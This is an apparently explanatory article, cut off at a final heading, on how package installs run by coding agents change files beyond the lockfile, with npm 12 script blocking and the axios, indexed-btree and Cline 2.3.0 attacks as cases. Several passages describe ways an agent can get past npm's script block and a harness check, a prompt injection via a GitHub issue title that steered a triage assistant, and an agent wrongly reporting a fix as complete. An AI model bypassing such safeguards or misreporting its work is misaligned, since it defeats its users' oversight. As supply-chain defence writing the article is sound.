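# What package installs by coding agents change outside the lockfile, and how to record and undo it

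## What an install changes and what the lockfile shows

Most programs depend on code that other people wrote. Developers distribute this code in packages, which are versioned archives that they upload to a registry, a server from which anyone can download them. JavaScript developers mostly use the npm registry, and Python developers use the Python Package Index (PyPI). A package manager is a program on the developer's machine that downloads packages from a registry and puts them where a project can find them. A program also called npm does this for JavaScript, and pip does it for Python.

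A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs shell commands to carry out a programming task. It runs the same `npm install` and `pip install` commands that a person would, and either one can change far more of the machine than the project it runs in. Developers usually look for these changes in the lockfile, which records only some of them.

### Manifests, dependencies and lockfiles

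A project lists the packages it needs, called direct dependencies, in a manifest such as `package.json` for npm or `pyproject.toml` for many Python projects. The packages that those dependencies need in turn are called transitive (or indirect) dependencies. For example, if a project lists version 1.1.3 of chalk, a small library that colours text in a terminal, npm also fetches ansi-styles because chalk needs it, even though the manifest doesn't list it. In a real project, transitive dependencies have further dependencies of their own, often many levels deep.

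Manifests usually give a range of versions, not a single one. The entry `^4.17.21` for the utility library lodash accepts 4.17.21 or any later 4.x release, so two people who install on different days may get different code. To prevent this, the package manager records the versions it picked in a lockfile. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) describes a lockfile as a record of the exact set of dependency versions, which developers use to speed up builds and verify what they download.

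*Lockfile format design and tradeoffs* (Nesbitt, 2026) reviews eleven lockfile formats. With some exceptions, they record each package's name, version, source, checksum and dependencies. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. The central fields in npm's lockfile, `package-lock.json`, are `version`, `resolved` (the download location) and `integrity` (the checksum). npm's documentation page *package-lock.json* recommends committing this file to Git, which keeps a project's history, so that teammates and build servers install identical packages. npm installs the packages themselves into a folder named `node_modules`, which then doesn't need to be committed.

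If a lockfile lists chalk 1.1.3 with a checksum, a later install from that lockfile either unpacks the same archive, byte for byte, or fails. But when the ranges in `package.json` no longer fit the locked versions, `npm install` picks new versions and rewrites the lockfile. The stricter `npm ci` stops with an error instead, though Nesbitt complains that most developers only discover it after something has broken. The checksum also covers only the archive as it came from the registry, not what happens once it is unpacked.

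### Install hooks

Some packages have a legitimate reason to run code during installation, because they don't work as soon as they are unpacked. better-sqlite3, a database library for JavaScript, contains C++ code and needs a compiled binary that matches the user's computer. It therefore includes an install hook, which is code that a package supplies and the package manager runs while installing it. *npm lifecycle scripts*, a documentation page for the JavaScript runtime Deno, uses better-sqlite3 as its example of a package whose build scripts a user might approve.

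npm's name for such hooks is lifecycle scripts. They are commands in the package's own `package.json`, under names such as `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall`, and npm hands them to the system shell. npm's *scripts* documentation recommends `install` and `preinstall` only for compilation on the user's machine. That is advice. The same page notes that a script need not be JavaScript, since any executable file will do, and without a sandbox around it a hook can read and write whatever the user can.

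Hooks are common outside npm too. In *Categorizing package manager clients*, Nesbitt (2025) lists RubyGems, Composer (for PHP), Cargo (for Rust) and Homebrew among the package managers that let packages run code, and Go and Elm among those that forbid it by design. He puts pip in both lists, which is correct because Python has two package formats. pip only unpacks a wheel, but it has to build a source distribution before installing it, and building runs code that the package supplies or chooses.

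For install scripts, npm's lockfile records only a flag, `hasInstallScript`, which marks a package that has a `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` script. It does not record the command, its exit status or the names of the files it wrote. The flag is also the same whether or not npm let the script run. npm 12, released on 8 July 2026 according to the developer blog coderbyheart, blocks dependencies' install scripts until the project approves them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced.

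The axios compromise of 2026 illustrates this limit. An attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used library for web requests, and published two bad versions. According to Nesbitt, these pulled in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose hook put a remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the machine) on the computers of people who installed it. The versions stayed up for two to three hours. Anyone who installed one during that time would have got an accurate lockfile, with the right version numbers, matching checksums and a new entry for plain-crypto-js. Someone reading the lockfile changes line by line could have noticed that entry, but the trojan itself has no entry because the hook installed it, not npm.

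Python's new standard lockfile has the same limit. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification*, an installer gets a source distribution, checks its size and checksum, and then builds the package. The format has no field for a checksum of what the build produces, or for anything else the build code changes.

### Installs that bypass the lockfile

With hooks the lockfile lists the package and misses the side effects. Other installs never reach the project's lockfile in the first place.

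- **Global installs.** `npm install -g typescript` installs the TypeScript compiler for the whole machine or user account and not for one project. On most Unix systems the files land in `/usr/local/lib/node_modules`, and npm links the command `tsc` into `/usr/local/bin`. The project's manifest and lockfile stay as they were.
- **One-off runs.** `npx` downloads a package and runs it at once. Nesbitt points out that it uses no lockfile and that tutorials, build scripts and, increasingly, coding agents rely on it.
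- **Unsaved installs.** With the option `--no-save`, npm puts a package into `node_modules` but writes it to neither `package.json` nor `package-lock.json`.
- **Plain pip.** `pip install requests` writes no lockfile. Python projects that want one use a further tool such as Poetry or uv.

Even a local install may put a package in an unexpected folder. According to npm's *folders* documentation, npm starts in the current directory, walks up the folder tree until it finds a `package.json` or a `node_modules` folder, and installs there. If the home directory contains a stray `node_modules` and the agent is working in an empty subfolder, npm installs the package in the home directory.

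### The install footprint

The install footprint is every file, setting and process that an install leaves changed, inside the project or outside it. Much of it is routine. For instance, npm saves each download to a cache before unpacking it. A cache is a directory, usually in the home folder, where a tool keeps downloads so that other projects can reuse them. On Linux and macOS, npm's cache is `~/.npm`, where `~` is the home folder. npm never empties the cache unprompted, so it grows with each new package.

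Changes to the shell last longer and matter more. When someone types `tsc`, the shell looks for a program of that name in a list of directories called PATH, and it takes the first match. A shell profile is a file such as `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc` whose commands run whenever a new shell starts. An installer that puts a program into `~/.local/bin` will often want the shell to find it, so it adds a line like this to the profile:

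`export PATH="$HOME/.local/bin:$PATH"`

In every new terminal, for every project, the shell now searches that directory first. If the directory also contains a program called `python`, the user gets that `python`. The line is convenient and normal, but it remains after the project that prompted it is gone.

The table lists the places an install can change. The paths are for Linux and macOS, and "Git" means the project's own repository.

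| Place | What an install may leave there | Does the lockfile show it? | Does Git show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder, tracked files | New entries in `package.json` and `package-lock.json`; edits to source files | Package versions and checksums only | Yes |
| Project folder, ignored files | `node_modules`, compiled binaries, a Python virtual environment (a private set of packages for one project) | The downloaded archives, not later changes to their contents | No |
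| Home-directory caches | Downloads in `~/.npm` | No | No |
| Global package directories | Packages in `/usr/local/lib/node_modules`, commands in `/usr/local/bin` | No | No |
| Shell profiles | A PATH line in `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc` | No | No |
| Tool settings | Configuration for the editor, npm, Git or the coding agent | No | Only files inside the project that Git does not ignore |
| System paths | Shared libraries in `/usr/lib`, service definitions in `/etc` | No | No |
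| Running processes | A background server that outlives the install | No | No |
| Off the machine | Data sent to a server, a package published from the user's account | No | No |

As the Git column shows, Git misses more of an install's changes than many developers would expect. It shows edits to source files well, but Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that version control tracks only selected files inside a repository. Git misses changes outside the repository and changes to ignored files, which in JavaScript projects normally include `node_modules`. It also doesn't track its own `.git` folder, which holds settings and scripts.

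The second row covers changes inside `node_modules`, which npm can miss. npm keeps a second, hidden lockfile in that folder to avoid rereading the whole tree, and decides whether that lockfile is still valid partly by comparing modification dates. npm warns that adding a file at `node_modules/foo/lib/bar.js` does not change the date on `node_modules/foo`, so the check still passes. A hook that added a file to a neighbouring package's subfolder would go undetected in the same way. `package-lock.json` would not change either, because its checksums cover the package archives, not the installed folders.

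### When an agent types the command

All of this also applies when a person runs the install, and few people inspect their shell profile afterwards, but an agent makes the problem worse. The harness, the program that executes the model's commands, passes the printed output back to the model, which learns nothing else about the install unless it investigates. Since version 7, npm has run hooks in the background and hidden their output unless the user sets `foreground-scripts`, so a hook can make many changes while npm prints little more than the number of packages it added. An approval prompt, where the harness asks the user before it runs something, does not help much because it shows only the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build` on a Rust project with a malicious dependency. The user sees a routine build command, while the dependency's build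 script reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and edits the shell configuration. A user who has clicked through many such prompts may well turn them off, and then often nobody is watching when the install runs.

### Four questions for each install

Malicious packages and well-behaved installers use the same places and mechanisms, so the same four questions apply to both kinds of case below.

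1. **What ran?** The command the agent typed is only the start. The answer has to include any hook, build step or further installer that the command set off, and the package it came from.
2. **What changed?** This means particular files, settings and processes in the places listed in the table, along with anything that left the machine.
3. **What recorded it?** Sometimes the lockfile or Git did. Sometimes only the package manager's own logs or the harness's transcript hold a trace, and in several of the malicious cases the record exists because researchers took the package apart afterwards.
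4. **What reverses it?** An uninstall command may do it, or a checkpoint (a saved state to which an agent product can return files), or someone with a text editor deleting one line from `~/.zshrc`. A stolen credential cannot be called back; its owner has to revoke it and issue a new one.

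## npm install scripts and their blocking by default in npm 12

Until July 2026, npm ran every dependency's install scripts without requiring approval. npm 12 blocks them until the project approves them, which removes the easiest way for an install to change files that the lockfile doesn't describe. How much this helps with a coding agent depends on which version of npm the agent runs and whether it can approve scripts itself.

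### What npm runs, and in what order

npm runs a dependency's `preinstall` script first, then `install`, then `postinstall`. Despite its name, `preinstall` runs after npm has unpacked the package into `node_modules`, since any file the script needs has to be there first. When npm installs a whole project, it also runs the project's own scripts, which npm lists as `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall`, `prepublish`, `preprepare`, `prepare` and `postprepare`. These come after the dependencies are in place, except that npm 12 moved the project's own `preinstall` to an earlier point, before npm fills `node_modules`.

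The `prepare` script does build work such as compiling TypeScript to JavaScript. npm normally doesn't run it on the user's machine for registry packages, because the author ran it before publishing. For a dependency that comes straight from a Git repository, npm fetches the source, installs everything needed to build it (including development-only dependencies), runs `prepare`, then packs and installs the result. One Git dependency can therefore set off a second install that the project's lockfile doesn't cover.

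npm can also run code for a package that declares no script at all. node-gyp is the tool that compiles C and C++ code for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and a file called `binding.gyp` holds its build instructions. If a package has this file in its top folder and defines no `preinstall` or `install` script of its own, npm runs `node-gyp rebuild`. Attackers have noticed. Gooding describes malware called Miasma that used a small `binding.gyp` to run code during `npm install`, and so got past scanners that only read the script fields (Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

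Every script starts in the top folder of its own package, wherever the user typed the command, but it is not confined to that folder. npm sets the variable `INIT_CWD` to the directory the user was in, so a script can easily find the project that triggered it. With the user's privileges, it can also read environment variables, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*. Developers often keep access tokens in these variables.

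npm's documentation used to add a safeguard: if root (the administrator account) started npm, scripts ran as the owner of the working directory. The npm team has since deleted that line as obsolete, according to npm's changelog. Anyone who types `sudo npm install` should therefore expect a permitted script to run as root.

### A benign hook: better-sqlite3

better-sqlite3, the database library from the previous section, needs a compiled binary, and each copy only works on one kind of processor, one operating system and a limited range of Node.js versions. Its `install` script first tries to download a ready-made binary that fits the machine. If there isn't one, the script calls node-gyp and compiles the code on the spot.

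Either way, the install creates `better_sqlite3.node` in `node_modules/better-sqlite3/build/Release`. That folder is inside the project, but Git normally ignores it and the lockfile has no checksum for the file. In the home folder, the download tool keeps a copy of the binary in npm's cache, and node-gyp saves the Node.js header files it compiles against, on Linux in `~/.cache/node-gyp`. Deleting `node_modules` removes the binary but leaves the cached files. These are harmless, so an unfamiliar file in a cache after an install is not by itself a sign of an attack.

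Gooding names sharp, bcrypt and node-sass as other packages that need a native build, and Cypress, Playwright, Puppeteer and Electron as packages that download a binary. Puppeteer, which controls a browser from JavaScript, downloads a full copy of Chrome and by default stores it under `~/.cache/puppeteer`, outside the project.

Package authors can often avoid an install script. Gooding reports that vlt, a package-manager company led by the former npm team lead Darcy Clarke, advises them to publish the binary for each platform as a separate small package and list these packages as optional dependencies, as the build tool esbuild does. npm then installs only the package that matches the user's platform. Because the binary arrives inside a registry archive, the lockfile can record a checksum for it, as for any other package.

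### How common install scripts are

Few npm packages have install scripts. In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) downloaded the metadata of 1,630,101 npm packages on 7 June 2021. They excluded about 136,000 that had no dependents and were also withdrawn, deprecated, or missing both a licence and a repository. They then searched the latest version of each remaining package for script names containing "install" and found them in 33,249 packages (2.2%). This count may be slightly high, since the search would also have matched names like `postuninstall`. Among the 14,892 most popular packages, 362 (2.4%) had an install script.

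The same study examined 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious and found that 93.9% had an install script. In 485 of them, the harmful command was in `package.json` itself, where the researchers could read it. Of these, 344 sent the user's data to an outside server, 115 downloaded and ran a malicious tool, 14 deleted files or folders, and 12 opened a remote shell.

From these commands the researchers drew up a list of keywords, such as `curl`, `wget` and `/etc/passwd`, and searched the 33,249 packages for them. Of the 74 matches, eleven were malicious, and all of these sent sensitive data to a particular address. Three months later npm had independently identified ten of them, and the researchers reported the last one. The other 63 matches were harmless, so a keyword like `curl` is weak evidence on its own. Eleven is a minimum, because a script such as `node install.js` contains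 no keyword, whatever `install.js` does.

These figures are out of date, because the registry has since more than doubled, to over 3.57 million packages. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and Guo and colleagues still give 2.2% in 2026. Of the 6,420 malicious package versions they collected themselves, 5,236 (81.6%) declare an install hook. JFrog, which sells software-security tools, estimates in *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* that about 53% of the past year's malicious npm attacks used one of the three routes that npm 12 restricts. The two numbers come from different samples, and JFrog's is a vendor's estimate, so the drop from 81.6% to 53% shouldn't be read as a trend. By either figure, a good share of npm malware needs no install script.

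Although only 2.2% of packages have install hooks, a developer or agent that installs a normal set of dependencies will often install a hook too. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which an average package implicitly trusts 79 others. If hooks were spread evenly, a set of 79 packages would include at least one hook about 83% of the time. They aren't spread evenly, so this figure is only a rough guide.

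### What npm 12 blocks

The change went into npm's code on 3 June 2026 in a pull request (a proposed code change) by JamieMagee (2026), and npm 12 came out five weeks later. GitHub (2026), which runs npm, applied the block to the automatic node-gyp build and to `prepare` scripts from Git repositories, local files and linked folders, as well as the three install scripts. The project's own scripts still run.

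npm 12 also restricts where packages can come from. GitHub's release notice, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), says that `--allow-git` and `--allow-remote` now default to `none`. npm therefore refuses to fetch dependencies, including dependencies of dependencies, from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Archives on the same host as the configured registry still install, according to npm's *Config* page. Users can set either option to `root` to allow only the sources named in the project's own `package.json`, or to `all` to restore the old behaviour.

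The Git rule exists because Git dependencies could run code during an install even with `--ignore-scripts`, the flag careful developers used to turn off install scripts. A Git dependency can include an `.npmrc`, npm's settings file, which can set the path of the program npm calls for Git operations. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* explains that a dependency could point this setting at another program, which npm would then run. `--ignore-scripts` didn't prevent this because no lifecycle script was involved.

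The rule on remote addresses also causes problems for legitimate projects. coderbyheart's *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* describes moving packages off JSR, another JavaScript registry, because npm treats JSR downloads as remote archives. A project with JSR packages deeper in its dependency tree has to set `allow-remote=all`, which also allows archives from any other address.

npm was late to all this. Stephane Robert's blog checked the publication dates in the npm registry: pnpm, a rival package manager, turned dependency scripts off by default in version 10, on 7 January 2025, eighteen months before npm. Bun, which combines a JavaScript runtime with a package manager, only runs the scripts of packages on a trusted list, which a project sets under `trustedDependencies`. pnpm has since gone further. Version 11, from April 2026, won't install a version that is less than 24 hours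 old. npm has a similar setting, `min-release-age`, but leaves it off. The waiting period would have been enough against the axios hijack, since the two bad versions were online for only a few hours, but it also delays urgent security fixes by a day.

### How a project approves a script

npm keeps approvals in a field called `allowScripts` in `package.json`. The command `npm install-scripts ls` lists the packages whose scripts nobody has reviewed yet, and `npm install-scripts approve` and `deny` record a decision (`npm approve-scripts` and `npm deny-scripts` are shorter names for the same commands). After a developer approves one package and denies another, the field might look like this:

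```json
"allowScripts": {
  "better-sqlite3@12.2.0": true,
  "telemetry-pkg": false
}
```

Approving doesn't run anything. The developer then has to run `npm rebuild`, which executes the newly approved scripts.

The first entry includes a version number because npm by default approves only the version installed at that moment. If an attacker later takes over better-sqlite3 and publishes a new version with a harmful hook, npm 12 treats the hook as unreviewed and skips it. With the option `--no-allow-scripts-pin`, npm writes only the package name, so the attacker's hook would run. Denials always cover every version, and a later `approve --all` does not override them.

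A team commits this field to Git with the rest of `package.json`. coderbyheart considers the main benefit to be that colleagues can review changes to the list of packages allowed to run code on a build server. For our four questions, `allowScripts` is also a new record. It shows whether the project permitted an install script, while the lockfile's `hasInstallScript` flag shows only that the package has one. Neither lists the files the script wrote.

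Gooding notes that npm's list of pending scripts shows the command each package would run, but not which files the command fetches, whether it contacts a server or whether it writes outside the package's folder. A contributor has proposed a fuller report. Until npm has one, the best option is to read the script before approving it, which is now easy because npm unpacks the package without running the script.

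When npm skips a script, it prints a warning and the install still succeeds. A skipped script causes an error only if the separate setting `strict-allow-scripts` is on, so coderbyheart's prediction that the first `npm ci` after the upgrade will fail loudly doesn't hold for skipped scripts by default. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, a help page for users of a website-building system that depends on better-sqlite3, warns that the install looks fine while the compiled file may be missing, so the failure appears later, when the program runs or during deployment. An agent that works too fast will miss the warning, and if the file is missing, the first test that opens a database will crash.

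### Global installs and npx

A global install has no project, and neither does a one-off run with `npx`, so there is no `package.json` in which to record an approval. With `-g`, `npm install-scripts approve` stops with an error called `EGLOBAL`. npm 12 still blocks the scripts in these cases, and the user names the exceptions on the command line:

`npm install -g --allow-scripts=canvas,sharp`

To make the exception permanent, the user runs `npm config set allow-scripts=canvas,sharp --location=user`, which writes the setting to the `.npmrc` in their home folder. Those packages can then run scripts in any global install or `npx` run by that user. The setting does not appear in any project's Git history, so a colleague reviewing the agent's work will not see it.

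The `--allow-scripts` flag is only for these uses. Chainguard, which sells hardened software images, notes in *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* that using the flag inside a project produces an `EALLOWSCRIPTS` error. This is sensible because the flag would otherwise let anyone bypass the committed list, although another flag does allow that.

### When the agent can approve

npm's documentation for these commands mentions no password, no confirmation by a person and no check on who is typing. An agent that can run `npm install` can normally run `npm install-scripts approve --all` as well. It can also edit `package.json`, which is part of its ordinary work. Or it can use `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, which npm describes as an emergency exit for migration and strongly discourages. That flag runs every dependency's script, including those the project has explicitly denied.

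These routes leave very different traces:

| What the agent does | Which scripts can run | Trace outside the agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| `npm install-scripts approve better-sqlite3`, then `npm rebuild` | Those of the installed version of better-sqlite3 | An entry in `package.json` |
| `npm install-scripts approve --all`, then `npm rebuild` | All unreviewed ones, but not denied ones | An entry in `package.json` for each package |
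| `npm install --dangerously-allow-all-scripts` | All, including denied ones | None in the project's settings |
| Adds `dangerously-allow-all-scripts=true` to the project's `.npmrc` | All, on this and every later install | A line in `.npmrc`, which Git shows if it tracks the file |
| `npm config set allow-scripts=canvas --location=user` | Those of canvas, in global installs and `npx` runs | A line in the `.npmrc` in the home folder |

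An agent can end up in this table without bad intentions. In the crashing database test, for example, a binary is missing because npm skipped an install script. Approving that script is the correct fix, and a competent developer would do the same. But `--all` fixes the test just as well, and it also approves everything else in the tree.

Code review comes too late to protect the machine the agent is working on, because a person sees the new line in a pull request only after the agent has approved the script and run it. Review does protect colleagues and build servers, which haven't yet installed that version. GitHub is stricter about publishing a package than about approving an install script, which doesn't require a person to confirm. It announced in the same release notice that, from about January 2027, certain long-lived access tokens will no longer be enough to publish, and a person will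 have to confirm with a second factor.

A team can add a safeguard in the harness, for example a rule that asks the user before any command containing `install-scripts approve`, `npm rebuild` or `dangerously-allow-all-scripts`. Checking for `npm rebuild` is the most useful, because an agent that approves a script by editing `package.json` by hand still has to run it. The agent could get around this check by deleting `node_modules` and installing again, which would also run the approved script.

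### Older versions of npm

The installed npm program enforces these rules, so even a careful allowlist in the repository gives no protection if the agent's machine has an old npm. ApostropheCMS explains that npm 11.16 and later 11.x versions print a preview of what npm 12 would block, then run the scripts anyway. Earlier versions run them without the preview.

Many machines are in this position because Node.js comes with its own copy of npm. Gooding reports that in July 2026 the npm team hoped to bring npm 12 to the existing Node.js 24 and 26 lines, but the decision belonged to the Node.js release team. npm 12 also needs at least Node.js 22.22.2, 24.15.0 or 26.0.0, depending on the line. An agent could go back to npm 11, on purpose or by copying an old recipe, if it runs `npx npm@11 install`, which fetches that version and installs the project with it.

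coderbyheart's answer is to declare the required npm version in `package.json` and to check it from the project's `prepare` script, so that an install with the wrong npm fails. This catches the mistake but doesn't prevent the damage. The project's `prepare` runs after the dependencies are in place, and by then an old npm has already run their hooks. It is safer to check the version before calling npm at all, for example when building the container the agent works in.

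A commenter on JamieMagee's pull request recommended `ignore-scripts=true` as the fallback for old npm versions. In the project's `.npmrc`, this setting stops the hooks in those versions. But npm 12 also follows it and gives it priority over the allowlist, so it also blocks the approved scripts, and somebody has to build better-sqlite3 by hand. According to Gooding, npm 12 only warns about a setting name it doesn't recognise in `.npmrc`, so a typo leaves the protection off.

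### indexed-btree: a payload with no hook

npm 12 would have blocked the hook in the axios attack, since hardly any project would have approved a package it had never heard of. It does nothing about harmful code in the library itself. That code runs when the program first uses the library, with the same user's privileges.

In September 2026, the security company Checkmarx described one such package, indexed-btree (The Hacker News, *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal*, 2026). It imitated sorted-btree, a legitimate library for keeping data in order, and had no install script. The attacker hid the loader in `set()`, the method for storing a value, so the malware started the first time someone used the library for its normal purpose.

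`set()` launched a second file, `sharedLoad.min.js`, which collected details about the machine and sent them to a Slack channel and a Telegram bot. It then read encrypted pieces of the next program from a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) and joined them. After that, it deleted its own files and removed the trigger from the package's code. The Hacker News reports millions of downloads and possible earnings of 109 ether, around €231,000. Download counts include automated fetches, so the number of victims may be far lower. Checkmarx linked ten more packages to the same operation, and npm has removed them all.

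Checkmarx reads the case as a sign that attackers are adapting to npm 12. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the attacker first uploaded indexed-btree on 18 June 2026, three weeks before npm 12 came out but when its new defaults were already public. Malware without install hooks also isn't new. Guo and colleagues collected 1,184 such package versions, published up to 2025. npm 12 will probably push more attackers to avoid install hooks, but we can't tell how many from one package.

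With an agent, the extra step hardly slows the attacker down, because an agent that adds a library usually runs the tests a minute later, in the same session and under the same account. The attack also leaves less evidence than a hook would, with no skipped script to review and no entry in `allowScripts`. The checksum in the lockfile still matches the original archive, but the malware has removed its code from the copy in `node_modules`, so someone who opens the folder after the attack finds ordinary code. The original may survive in npm's cache in the home folder, so it is best to inspect the cache before emptying it. Uninstalling the package removes the library but not anything the second program put elsewhere on the machine, and any credentials that program could have read need replacing.

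## Cline 2.3.0: an install hook that made a global install

Cline is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and users normally install it globally with `npm install -g cline`. On 17 February 2026, five months before npm 12 came out, an attacker published version 2.3.0, whose install hook also installed OpenClaw, a second agent, globally. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can access the terminal and disk. The attacker added nothing else, so everything the hook changed can be traced from one command.

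### The release of 17 February

Cline's maintainers compared the attacker's version, 2.3.0, with the legitimate 2.2.3, as Rizwan reports in *Post-mortem* (2026). The main program file, `dist/cli.mjs`, had the same checksum in both. Only `package.json` differed, with a new version number and one new script:

```json
"postinstall": "npm install -g openclaw@latest"
```

The attacker published 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Earlier releases had come from an automated GitHub workflow and included a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and build. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary npm account and had no attestation.

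The maintainers did not publish a clean version, 2.4.0, until 11:23 a.m. They deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Deprecating a version only attaches a warning to it. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the archive was still available afterwards, so a project that had locked 2.3.0 could keep installing it, including the hook.

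Rizwan traces the stolen publishing token to an AI assistant that sorted Cline's GitHub issues and that anyone could steer by writing instructions in an issue's title. The exact method of theft is unconfirmed, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. The maintainers had tried to revoke the token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. The npm page they used to check showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

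Likhith puts the downloads of 2.3.0 at about 4,000. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog headline that counts each download as a machine, but this is an overcount because automated fetches never run the hook. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 is close to normal traffic. The hook did run on some machines, since Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

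### What the line changed on disk

Suppose an agent ran `npm install -g cline` that morning with npm 11. npm unpacked Cline and passed the `postinstall` line to the shell, which started a second npm. The second npm looked up the latest OpenClaw, downloaded it with its dependencies and installed it globally. On most Unix systems, this created the folder `/usr/local/lib/node_modules/openclaw` and the link `/usr/local/bin/openclaw`, so `openclaw` could be run from any terminal. npm also left the downloaded archives in `~/.npm`. If the machine already had OpenClaw, the hook would have replaced it with the newest version.

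If a project listed Cline as an ordinary dependency, Cline went into the project's `node_modules`, but OpenClaw still went into the global directory because the hook's npm command included `-g`. If root owned that directory and the user was not root, the hook failed with a permission error, which made the Cline install fail too. With `sudo npm install -g cline`, both installs worked.

OpenClaw may also have edited the shell profile, because it has install hooks of its own and npm 11 runs them. A copy of its source code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, contains a `postinstall` script that sets up tab completion, the feature that finishes a half-typed command when the user presses Tab. The script skips this step on build servers. Elsewhere it adds a line to the profile, which in Hugging Face's *completion-cli.ts* has this form for zsh, the default shell on macOS:

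`source <(openclaw completion --shell zsh)`

The copy may differ from the version that npm fetched on 17 February. Neither Rizwan nor Plate mentions a changed profile, but one is possible and worth checking for.

The sources disagree about whether the hook also left a background service, but it almost certainly didn't. OpenClaw's Gateway is a local server that can start with the machine and stay running. Likhith warns that OpenClaw installs itself as such a service, giving an attacker a permanent foothold. Plate found that the hook neither installed nor started the Gateway. This fits OpenClaw's *Install* page, where the service needs a separate command, `openclaw onboard --install-daemon` or `openclaw gateway install`. An LWN reader adds that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it an API key (a credential for using a language model), which the hook didn't supply. Likhith also cites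 a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the hook requested the latest version.

### Why no lockfile lists OpenClaw

A global install of Cline has no project, so there was no project lockfile to update. A project that depended on Cline would have had a lockfile entry like this one, shortened here:

```json
"node_modules/cline": {
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "integrity": "sha512-ZYoMvFhYaxzC...",
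  "hasInstallScript": true
}
```

The lockfile entry is accurate, as it was in the axios attack. But it doesn't lead to OpenClaw, because npm fills the lockfile from the dependencies that packages declare, and Cline's `package.json` didn't declare OpenClaw. The hook started a second npm process, which ran in global mode and wrote nothing to the project. The first npm process detected only whether the hook had succeeded.

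Because npm installed OpenClaw, `npm ls -g` lists it as a top-level package, as if the user had asked for it, with nothing to connect it to Cline. Someone who finds it weeks later can compare the folder's creation time with the time of the Cline install. They can also look in `~/.npm/_logs`, where each npm process writes its own log, but npm keeps only the last ten by default, so on a busy machine the relevant logs may be gone within hours.

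The best record was on the registry, in the fields that had alerted StepSecurity. `npm view cline@2.3.0` prints a version's public metadata, so a developer or an agent could have noticed the missing attestation before installing it. Plate points out that this is practical only for direct dependencies, and that the package manager would have to check the hundreds or thousands below them.

### Removing OpenClaw

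Updating Cline repairs only Cline. `npm install -g cline@latest` replaces its folder and `npm uninstall -g cline` deletes it, but OpenClaw stays in both cases, because npm treats the two as unrelated packages. An agent that updates Cline and sees 2.4.0 from `cline --version` could easily report the problem as solved. Rizwan's instructions have a separate command for the second package:

```
cline --version
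npm install -g cline@latest
npm uninstall -g openclaw
```

This is nearly enough if nobody has used OpenClaw on the machine. Before running the last line, it is worth asking whether the user installed OpenClaw on purpose. The Gateway also needs checking first. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* guide recommends removing the Gateway service before the program, because OpenClaw's own command is the simplest way to remove the service, and the service may keep running after the program is gone.

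| Place | What may be there | How to check | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background service | Nothing, unless someone set up the Gateway | `openclaw gateway status` | `openclaw gateway uninstall`, before removing the program |
| Global package directory | OpenClaw and its dependencies | `npm ls -g openclaw` | `npm uninstall -g openclaw` |
| Command directory | A link called `openclaw` | `command -v openclaw` | The same uninstall command |
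| Shell profile | Possibly a completion line | `grep -in openclaw ~/.zshrc ~/.bashrc` | Deleting the line by hand |
| `~/.openclaw` | Probably nothing until someone sets up OpenClaw | `ls ~/.openclaw` | Deleting it by hand, after saving any work inside |
| npm cache | Downloaded archives | No need | `npm cache clean --force`, which empties the whole cache |

If someone has removed the program but the Gateway is still running, its service definition is at `~/Library/LaunchAgents/ai.openclaw.gateway.plist` on macOS and `~/.config/systemd/user/openclaw-gateway.service` on Linux. The guide gives the commands to stop the service on each system before deleting the file.

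OpenClaw also has an `openclaw uninstall --all` command, which removes more than most victims of this attack need to. It deletes the service, the settings and the workspaces (the folders where the assistant keeps its files), so it could destroy the work of someone who was using OpenClaw before February. Adding `--dry-run` shows what it would delete. The command leaves the npm package installed, so `npm uninstall -g openclaw` is still necessary afterwards.

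That uninstall command can also leave the package in place. Developers who keep several versions of Node.js often have a separate global directory for each, and npm searches only the active version's directory. If the hook ran under Node 22 and the clean-up runs under Node 24, npm finds nothing to remove and reports no error. It is therefore best to open a new terminal and run `command -v openclaw` again. The output also helps identify what installed any remaining copy. For example, a command at `/usr/bin/openclaw` may belong to the operating system's package manager, since Red Hat Bugzilla's *Review Request* concerns a Fedora package that puts it there.

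If a leftover completion line calls `openclaw` directly, every new terminal prints an error once the program is gone. If another program of that name later appears on PATH, every new terminal will run it. Newer versions of OpenClaw write the line under the comment `# OpenClaw Completion`, which makes it easy to find.

Plate sees no need to replace credentials, which is reasonable because the hook contained a single visible command and OpenClaw does nothing until someone configures it.

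### Would npm 12 have stopped it?

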